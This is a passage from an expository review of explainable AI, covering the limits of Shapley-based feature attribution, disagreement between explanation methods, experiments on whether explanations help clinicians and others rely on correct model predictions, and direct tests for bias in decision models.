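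|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are two possible orders, and each has a weight of one half. Under independent replacement, income raises the expected output by 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and postcode never changes it:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac12(0.5-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

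Under conditioning, whichever feature comes first gets all the credit:

$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.25$$

Both pairs of scores add up to 0.5, so both are complete. But the second pair gives half the credit to a feature that the model never uses, which also breaks linearity. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives this example in abstract form.

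An auditor who took the 0.25 as proof that the lender uses postcodes would be wrong. But the scores could not prove that the lender ignores postcodes either. Suppose the lender switched to a model that outputs postcode and ignores income. Every applicant in the data would get the same decision as before, and conditioning would again give each feature 0.25, so the auditor could not tell the two models apart. Independent replacement would distinguish them, because it gives the second model's postcode 0.5 and its income 0. However, a score of 0 for postcode does not prove that a model treats races equally. If most applicants of one race live in postcode 0, the model that reads only income turns most of them down, just as the model that reads only postcode does.

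Researchers disagree about which version to use. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning and replaced features independently only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the correct version, because finding an input's effect on a program's output means setting that input and leaving the others as they usually are. They argue that this requires no theory of how income and postcode are related. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports the opposing view, that giving credit to an unused feature can help expose an undesirable proxy, as in redlining, where lenders refused loans by neighbourhood.

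Each choice also has a technical drawback. Conditioning requires another model of how the features are related. Independent replacement runs the lender's model on people who do not exist, such as an applicant with income 1 and postcode 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that some researchers object that this can produce implausibly large scores when features are highly correlated. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes using knowledge of which features cause which, but an auditor would then have to defend a causal account of income and postcode before computing any scores.

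### Opposite behaviour behind the same score

Independent replacement gets the postcode example right, but its scores can still mislead. Take a model with one feature, income on a scale from 0 to 10, and an applicant at 5. In the baseline, half the people have an income of 1 and half have 9. Here are two models the lender might be running:

| Output at income | 1 | 5 | 9 | Baseline average | Score for the applicant |
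|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising model | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Falling model | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If straight lines join the points, a small rise in income helps the applicant under the first model and hurts them under the second. The score is 0.2 in both cases because completeness makes it depend only on the gap between the output and the average. It therefore contains no information about the slope at 5.

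Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general theorem about hypothesis tests. A user wants to decide between two claims about how the model behaves when one feature moves a little way from its present value, for example that the output rises (the null hypothesis) or falls (the alternative). The user sees only the attribution and applies some rule to it. The rule's specificity is the probability that it keeps the null when the null is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the claim. For any complete and linear method, and any rule,

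$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A person who ignored the model and rejected the null hypothesis with a fixed probability would do equally well, since the two sides are equal for that person.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must include cases outside the small range in question. One such training example is enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size are. The first condition excludes yes-or-no inputs, so the theorem does not directly cover an audit of the effect of recorded sex.

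As in the income example, the proof uses two models, one that matches the null hypothesis near the input and one that matches the alternative. Far from the input, each model has a straight-line piece whose slope is set so that the model's average over the baseline gives a score of zero. Because both models produce the same score, the user's rule gives the same answer for both, and any change that makes it more accurate on one model makes it equally less accurate on the other.

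This rules out two common inferences. A rejected applicant wants to know whether increasing a feature would increase the output, but a positive score does not in general mean that it would, and a score of zero does not mean the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may be right, but the scores alone do not guarantee it.

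A worst case over all possible models might not be typical of the models people train, so the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They varied each feature by up to a tenth of its range and compared the network's response with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments, both at finding the helpful direction of change and at identifying the features to which the network was sensitive. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but were also near chance on images. Ordinary training therefore does not automatically remove the problem, although the figures may not carry over to a lender's model because these were small networks and standard benchmarks.

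Their remedy is to state the question precisely and put it to the model directly, by running the model on changed inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$ when a feature varies within a range $\delta$, and that the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit of the feature. A test with $n$ runs of the model then raises no false alarms and has a sensitivity of

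$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five runs give a sensitivity of 92 per cent. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90 per cent takes roughly 20,000 runs. The user also needs to know $L$, which may be hard to establish for a deep network.

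### How often explanations conflict

People who use several explanation methods can see them contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They minded when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, since the methods use different scales. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

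The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations $A$ and $B$ have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

A stricter measure also requires each shared feature to have the same rank. On this measure, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 over the top 11 words for a network that sorted news articles by topic. On images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. The correlation between LIME and a version of SHAP was 0.90 when they ranked patches of a picture, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad over single pixels was 0.001.

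Later measurements vary just as widely. On pictures of clothing, *A lightweight hybrid deep learning approach for fashion mnist classification* reports a rank correlation of 0.63 between integrated gradients and LIME, but only 0.22 between LIME and SHAP. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* reports no correlation above 0.11 between SHAP, LIME and a third method. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 between SHAP and LIME for three models that combine many decision trees, but only 0.24 for a single tree. These studies differ in data, models and measures, so they don't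 establish a typical rate of disagreement, and a user has to measure it for the model at hand.

Even a single method can give different explanations for the same prediction. SHAP has to sample, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) repeated the sampling five times for each prediction. The leading feature stayed first in 96 to 97 per cent of runs on two datasets but in only 70.2 per cent on a third. Better sampling raised that to 80.3 per cent. Retraining adds more variation. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that read electrocardiograms and differed only in their random starting point. All were accurate, but their attributions had an average correlation of 0.52.

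Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. When two features carry nearly the same information, retraining can produce an equally good model that ranks them in the opposite order. An explanation that ranks one above the other must then either change between the models or be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to report a tie. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed unstable rankings. They apply the result to an audit of whether a model relies more on a proxy for race, such as postcode, than on a correlated feature such as income. If the two are about equally important, the audit will rank the proxy higher about half the time, depending on the random seed used in training.

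That is a serious objection to drawing conclusions about the lender's data or training method from one model. It is a weaker objection to explaining the model the lender uses, because only that model decides the applicant's case, and Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP computes the model's Shapley values correctly. They recommend averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. The average is stable, but it describes a group of models that may not include the one that rejected the applicant.

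Practitioners have no agreed way to settle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same prediction by a network trained on the COMPAS data. When the explanations disagreed and one came from SHAP, participants chose it 67 per cent of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or recency, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky for anyone looking for faults, because a faithful explanation of a faulty model ought to look strange.

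Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the disagreements and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's summary says that 86 per cent of responses showed arbitrary rules or no answer, a figure based on only 12 of these 14 people. The finding is still worrying, because a developer can make a discriminatory model produce innocent-looking explanations.

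### When an attribution can still be informative

Defenders of attribution can reply that the theorems allow for absurdly complicated models. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how much simpler a model has to be for its explanations to be informative. They start with all the models in a class that would give an applicant the same prediction, then remove those that would give a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other people than the original set could.

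By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, which can always add branches to fit the sample. It becomes informative if the depth is limited to $K$, because the tree then has at most $2^K$ leaves, and a large enough sample uses them all. Similarly, a gradient is uninformative about differentiable functions in general but informative if the slope cannot change too quickly. The proofs are for tabular data.

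This reply succeeds for small models, but an explanation counts as "informative" if it rules out anything at all about other people's predictions, which may fall far short of answering an auditor's question. A limit can also be too loose to help much, since a tree of depth 30 may have over a billion end points. Günther and colleagues conjecture that useful local explanations exist for every input only if the model is already simple. If so, attributions guarantee least for the models that most need explaining, which supports Rudin's case for using readable models where they are accurate enough. Günther and colleagues accept that this may not be a big problem for debugging, but see it as a challenge in safety-critical and legal settings.

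Another reply is that much of the disagreement comes from using the methods to answer different questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests independent replacement to find out what would happen if someone changed an input, and conditioning to find out what an input reveals about the likely prediction. The two answers coincide when the features are independent, but there is no reason to expect this otherwise. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this view. On the COMPAS data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which also measures sensitivity. Integrated gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, which also measures a contribution, but the two pairs disagreed with each other.

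Stating a question precisely also makes it easier to notice when a correct score answers a different one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that many popular methods give credit to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. For example, a microphone that records only background hum reveals nothing about what a speaker is saying, but a model can use it to subtract the hum from another recording. Giving that microphone credit accurately describes the model, but wrongly suggests that the microphone's recording contains information about the speech. Explanations can still conflict when the question is precise, because sampling errors and retraining produce different answers to the same question.

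A user can also check an attribution by intervening on the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this for features that a sparse autoencoder had found, and the SHAP rankings disagreed with the measured effects. When the researchers inserted sentiment into a text, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features involved, with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted sentiment, it did little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.520 and 0.509, although a separate readout registered the deletion correctly in 77 per cent of cases. This is probably because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A low SHAP score is therefore poor evidence that a feature has no effect.

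To check the lender's model, the auditor runs it once more with the applicant's postcode changed from 1 to 0 and income left at 1. The output stays at 1, so the postcode did not affect this decision, even if an attribution method assigns it credit. To find out whether income is a proxy for race, the auditor has to compare the decisions that people of different races receive.

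## Experiments on trust: do explanations help people rely on the right predictions?

The theorems about feature attribution concern what a person can validly infer from an explanation, but people don't always draw valid inferences. A doctor may ignore a faithful heat map or feel reassured by a meaningless one. Researchers test whether explanations improve decisions by giving people a task and a model that is sometimes wrong, showing explanations to only some of the people, and counting the mistakes each group makes.

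### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Lipton pointed out that "trust" in a model can mean several things. An experiment needs a definition that can be measured. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that a model will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how much the model's output changes what the person does. A tired doctor may rely on a model she distrusts, and another doctor may praise a model in a questionnaire but then ignore its output.

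Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1 - m}$$

Here $p_1$ is a person's estimate before seeing the model's, $m$ is the model's estimate and $p_2$ is the person's final estimate. Suppose a sonographer, who carries out ultrasound scans, thinks a fetus is 27 weeks old and the model estimates 29. If she changes her answer to 28, she has moved halfway to the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5.

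Whether she should have moved depends on which estimate was closer to the truth. Nicolson and colleagues call reliance appropriate if a person moves towards the model's estimate when it is more accurate than their own first estimate, and does not when it is less accurate. Following a less accurate estimate is over-reliance, and ignoring a more accurate one is under-reliance.

For questions with a right answer, the accuracy of a person working with a model is

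$$A = a\,c + (1-a)\,r$$

where $a$ is the model's accuracy, $c$ is the share of its correct predictions that the person accepts, and $r$ is the share of its wrong predictions that the person replaces with the right answer. More trust tends to raise $c$ and lower $r$. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, raising $c$ by ten points and lowering $r$ by ten points improves accuracy by eight points, although the person has become no better at telling good predictions from bad ones. The same change does harm wherever the model is wrong more often than right, which may be the case for one group of patients even if the model is accurate overall. Greater trust is therefore a poor goal, and even greater accuracy doesn't prove that explanations have improved anyone's judgement.

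### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

A 2023 trial in *JAMA*, led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read nine short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The researchers calculated accuracy by dividing the number of correct diagnoses by the total number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist, a trade publication.

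The clinicians assessed two cases without a model, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0 per cent. Six other cases came with a model's predictions, three from a sound model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

| Model | Heat map | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
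|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Sound | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The heat maps may have made performance slightly worse, or they may have prevented more than half of the drop in performance that the model caused. The trial rules out, with reasonable confidence, that they prevented all of it.

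Clinicians had a fair chance of noticing the bias from the heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. According to a caption from the university, the team had trained the model to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age.

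The explanation in this example described the model correctly, so it cannot have failed because it was unfaithful. To use it, a clinician had to see bright patches on the bones, work out that the model was responding to bone density, connect bone density with age, and conclude that the prediction should be ignored. Jabbour said that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Some people who rated dog-breed classifiers had likewise noticed odd maps and still recommended the model.

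The clinicians read written cases rather than treating patients, and they saw each model only three times. Doctors who work with a model for months may learn where it fails, and may also stop looking at the heat maps.

### Ten clinicians estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues studied a smaller group, nine sonographers and one junior doctor in obstetrics, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. Sonographers normally do this by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart, so judging by eye was new to them. Each participant went through 65 images in three stages at least a day apart, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation.

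The model compares parts of a new image with parts of images from its training data. Its explanations mark the matching parts with heat maps and boxes, so that a clinician can see, for example, that a fetus resembles one of about 30 weeks. Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates. It fell further, to 14.3 days, when they also saw the explanations, but this second change was not statistically significant. All the participants saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some of this small improvement.

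The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, and participants would have been more accurate if they had always copied it. In the final stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. Explanations did not significantly change the average weight of advice, which went from 0.65 to 0.71, or the share of cases with appropriate reliance, which went from 65.8 to 69.2 per cent. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which was also not a significant change, while participants' confidence in their own estimates rose slightly but significantly.

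The averages hide large differences between participants. Six made smaller errors with explanations and four made larger ones. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent of images, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97 to 69 per cent and their average error rose by 4.4 days. This participant said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". A third found that the highlighted regions often had no relation to the image being examined.

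Participants who called the explanations helpful tended to improve. But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and clinical experience, predicted who would improve. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real predictor or a modest average benefit. It provides stronger evidence that the same explanation can affect two clinicians in opposite ways.

### What other medical imaging studies found

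Results from a wider search look more favourable at first. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 reported that explanations raised it. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

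The reviewers rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias, meaning that few features of their design were likely to distort the results. Thirty-three studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers automatically rated those with fewer than ten as high-risk.

The count of 23 improvements also includes at least one study in which the explanations made no significant difference. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent unaided, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The prediction improved accuracy significantly, but adding the maps brought no further significant gain. Comparing the first figure with the last would wrongly attribute the prediction's gain to the explanations.

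Two more of the eight low-risk studies found no benefit for diagnosis. In one, 45 emergency doctors received predictions and heat maps during real shifts and did not change their diagnoses, although the model was highly accurate. In the other, when 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer received more detailed explanations, they found them harder to understand, did not trust the model more, and made less accurate diagnoses.

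Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians followed the model on 86 per cent of the cases it had misclassified. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to prevent this kind of error, such as opposing arguments that the doctor had to weigh up. It seems fairly easy to raise trust but much harder to make it depend on whether the model is right.

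### A model that people could read in full

These medical trials tested post-hoc methods or partly readable networks, so a defender of interpretability could blame the explanations. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided that objection by using a linear model simple enough to need no separate explanation. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with the model's help.

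The model used either two or eight features, and participants either could see its weights or could not. Every version made the same predictions for the apartments used to compare all the groups, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions, which makes it the most interpretable version by the standard of forward simulation. But they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature closed box, even though in the first experiment they said they were more confident in the model. Almost everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model more.

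The model made a large error on an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who could not. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the figures on the screen distracted people from the apartment. In their third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than people shown the weights had previously. In the fourth, the researchers added a line of text pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

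The experiment shows that a faithful and readable account of a model can make people less likely to catch its errors when they use it case by case. This complicates the argument that readable models lead to better decisions. Rudin found that such models help people find mistakes in the data, but this experiment did not test that.

### Teams that do better than either member

A hospital has little reason to pair a doctor with a model if one of them would do better alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that most earlier experiments on explanations had studied such pairs. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51.1 per cent accuracy alone and 74.6 per cent with a model and its explanations, while the model alone reached 87.0 per cent. When the model is so much more accurate than people, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise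 their accuracy and look like a success.

They therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, with help from a model that was right 84 per cent of the time, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 65 per cent of the time. The comparison was demanding because even people in the basic condition saw the model's confidence as well as its prediction. Other participants also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words chosen by LIME or a human expert. For the LSAT, it was a short argument written by an expert.

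In every task, people working with the model did better than people or the model alone. On the beer reviews, people shown the model's prediction and confidence were 89 per cent accurate, against 84 per cent for the model and 82 per cent for people without help. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. People who also saw the standard explanation of the model's predictions were 88 per cent accurate on the beer reviews.

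This happened because explanations made people more likely to accept a prediction whether it was right or wrong. Explanations tended to improve people's accuracy when the model was right. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, they reduced accuracy when the model was wrong, which largely cancelled the gain. But on book reviews, they helped people when the model was wrong, possibly because most of its errors were obvious to human readers.

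Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the model less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, because doubting its answer did not tell them the right one. Replacing LIME's highlights with an expert's did not help either, although participants liked them. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the expert's highlights called the assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the model's confidence.

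### People who understood a biased model and trusted it less

In one experiment, explanations did lower trust in a model that deserved less trust because it favoured men. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) asked 818 people, most with little or no machine learning experience, about the model, which recommended whether to grant loans. Participants saw seven scenarios, including one in which a man and a woman received different recommendations although their recorded features were identical except for gender.

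Each person saw one kind of display explaining the model, such as LIME's bar chart or one of two SHAP plots. Comprehension scores averaged about 39 for displays that explicitly showed the size and direction of each feature's effect, and about 23 for displays where people had to work these out. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, with a correlation of −0.28.

Comprehension seems to have lowered trust because it revealed the bias. In the researchers' mediation model, each additional point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.63, while the direct effect of comprehension on trust was close to zero.

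That analysis is correlational, so the researchers also changed the displays and the model. Adding explicit values to a display that lacked them improved comprehension and perception of bias, and lowered trust. Replacing the biased model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Both results are encouraging because trust moved in the direction the model's behaviour justified.

In the last experiment, the researchers kept the model biased but made its display more complicated. People perceived less bias and trusted the model more, though their understanding of it hardly changed. A company could therefore use the design of its explanations to win trust for a discriminatory model.

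The study measured trust by asking participants questions, not by having them decide on loans. One question was whether the model used discriminatory factors, which invited people to look for them. Still, the study's explanations made bias easier to recognise than those in the Michigan trial. A person needs no training to object to a large bar next to the word "sex", whereas the Michigan clinicians saw a coloured patch on a collarbone and had to infer that it stood for age.

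### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain an answer in fluent prose, which spares readers from decoding a heat map but may make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems from the entrance examination for India's top engineering colleges. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument but mostly could not solve the problems. Each condition had 25 participants, and each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of which were right.

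| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgement, but their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. The chain of thought left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged and raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points. People who saw it judged 60.4 per cent of answers correctly, the same share as those who saw both sides. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so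 differences of a few points could be due to chance.

When people rated a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 87 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 56 per cent of the time. When they rated it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36 per cent of the time and judged it correctly 67 per cent of the time. They seem to have taken a muddled chain of thought as a warning. Polishing explanations to satisfy readers would remove that warning, and people rated the one-sided arguments most helpful.

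Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of such explanations depends on the task. In their first experiment, 27 people attempted visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw a model's answer. After they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not, at 48.8 per cent. In a second experiment with 100 people, written explanations again brought no significant gain over the answer alone.

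Their third experiment used LSAT questions and a model that was right on six questions out of ten. Twenty people in each group saw the following:

| Shown with the prediction | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
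| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The language model's explanations raised both $c$ and $r$, so people were not just agreeing more often. The group that saw these explanations was also the only one to do better than the model alone. The groups were small, but the advantage was large and statistically significant. The expert's explanations came from Bansal's experiment and did not help in either study, which makes it less likely that any explanation would help people on the LSAT. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

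Doctors have not yet shown a comparable gain. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions using a conversational system that presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format affected trust, speed and mental effort but not accuracy. Accuracy was above 95 per cent even when the system was less reliable, so a format could hardly improve it. The study also had no comparison group without explanations.

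### Why explanations often fail to help

Critics and defenders of these methods interpret the disappointing results differently. The explanations may have been poor, people may not have learned to use them, or checking an explanation may have taken as much work as doing the task.

Some of the explanations were poor, and better ones sometimes help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in which examples of similar cases improved people's classifications of incomes and biographies, while saliency explanations did not. Ud Din and colleagues also found that examples and named concepts were more clearly linked to better decisions than heat maps were. But faithfulness alone is not enough to help people rely on the right predictions. The apartment model's weights perfectly explained its predictions, and the heat map that highlighted bones correctly showed what the biased pneumonia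 model used.

Lack of training is harder to rule out. None of Nicolson's participants had used heat maps to analyse images before. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) reports that users' experience and openness affected which explanations helped them guess locations. Bansal's participants labelled 50 reviews and learned after each one whether they had been right, yet explanations still brought no overall gain. Such practice is different from instruction in spotting a faulty model, however, and these trials did not compare clinicians with and without that instruction.

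The cost of checking explains more of the pattern. Suppose a model is wrong with probability $1-a$, a check catches an error with probability $d$, and catching one saves a loss of $L$. Ignoring false alarms, a check that costs $k$ is worth making only if

$$(1-a)\,d\,L > k$$

If a model is wrong one time in ten and checking its explanations catches half of its errors, checking is worthwhile only if twenty checks are less of a burden than one error. A doctor can't tell whether a highlighted patch of lung really shows pneumonia without reading the X-ray, which is the job the model was supposed to help with. Someone shown highlighted words in a beer review still has to read the review to know whether they are typical of it. An LSAT argument is easier to check because the reader can compare each step with a short passage on the same screen. A bar labelled "sex" in a chart explaining a loan decision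 is easier still, because people can object to it without knowing whether the applicant would repay.

This account also has a problem, because people often skip easy checks. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments in which language models' explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that few people open the sources. The effort of checking also cannot explain why an expert's arguments helped LSAT candidates so much less than a language model's did.

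The apartment experiment suggests a simpler remedy than a fuller explanation. One sentence drawing attention to an unusual apartment undid the harm of showing the model's weights, because people already knew that three bathrooms and one bedroom is an odd combination and only had to notice it. A hospital could similarly warn doctors that a pneumonia model tends to overestimate the risk for patients over 80, but only after someone had discovered the error.

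## Detecting bias: explanations compared with direct tests of decisions

An auditor can find out whether a model treats men and women differently by comparing its decisions, without any explanation of how it reaches them. Finding out why is harder and may require looking inside the model. Bias here means a systematic shift in decisions caused by an attribute of the input. Such a shift is not always unfair, since an employer may have good reason to prefer fluent English speakers for some jobs but not for others.

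### Differences in outcomes and their causes

Suppose a model screens 100 men and 100 women and recommends interviewing 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The women's selection rate is 70 per cent of the men's, which is below the 80 per cent that American regulators use as a rough warning level. But these rates can't show whether the women had less relevant experience or the model scored them lower because of their names.

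To separate such causes, Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, divide the effect of a protected attribute, such as race, on an application's score into three parts:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} + \text{effect through qualifications} + \text{effect through proxies}$$

Qualifications are education and work experience, which may justify a difference under American employment law. Proxies are names and addresses, which reveal a person's group but have little to do with the job. The direct effect is the part of a group's effect on the score that passes through neither. These effects can cancel out. If a group's longer experience raises its average score by three points and the model's response to its names lowers it by three, the group averages match even though the model scores members lower for their names. Yu and colleagues had eight models score 60,800 résumés built from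 American population statistics and found five patterns of discrimination that were not visible in the overall gaps.

The method needs only résumés and scores, so an auditor can trace a difference to particular facts about applicants without examining the model's internals. But the auditor must decide which facts count as qualifications, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that classifications other than theirs are possible.

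### Why deleting a protected attribute is not enough

Deleting race from the data often fails to prevent discrimination because other inputs carry the same information, as postcodes do in a segregated city. Medical images have no race field to delete, and radiologists generally believe that a patient's race is almost impossible to tell from a chest X-ray. Yet Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks that predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including on images from other collections.

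The researchers could not find out what the networks relied on. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a model that combined it with age, sex and disease reached about 0.65. When they divided the images into nine squares, removing any one square made little difference, and in most cases a single square worked nearly as well as the whole image. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. A developer therefore can't remove race from an X-ray by cropping it or masking one region.

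A network that can recognise a patient's race does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. A hospital has to compare the network's errors for each group to find out whether some patients are worse off. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier research in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than white and male ones. That comparison shows the harm, but not whether the models' ability to recognise race caused it.

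### Résumé screeners that looked fair in simple tests

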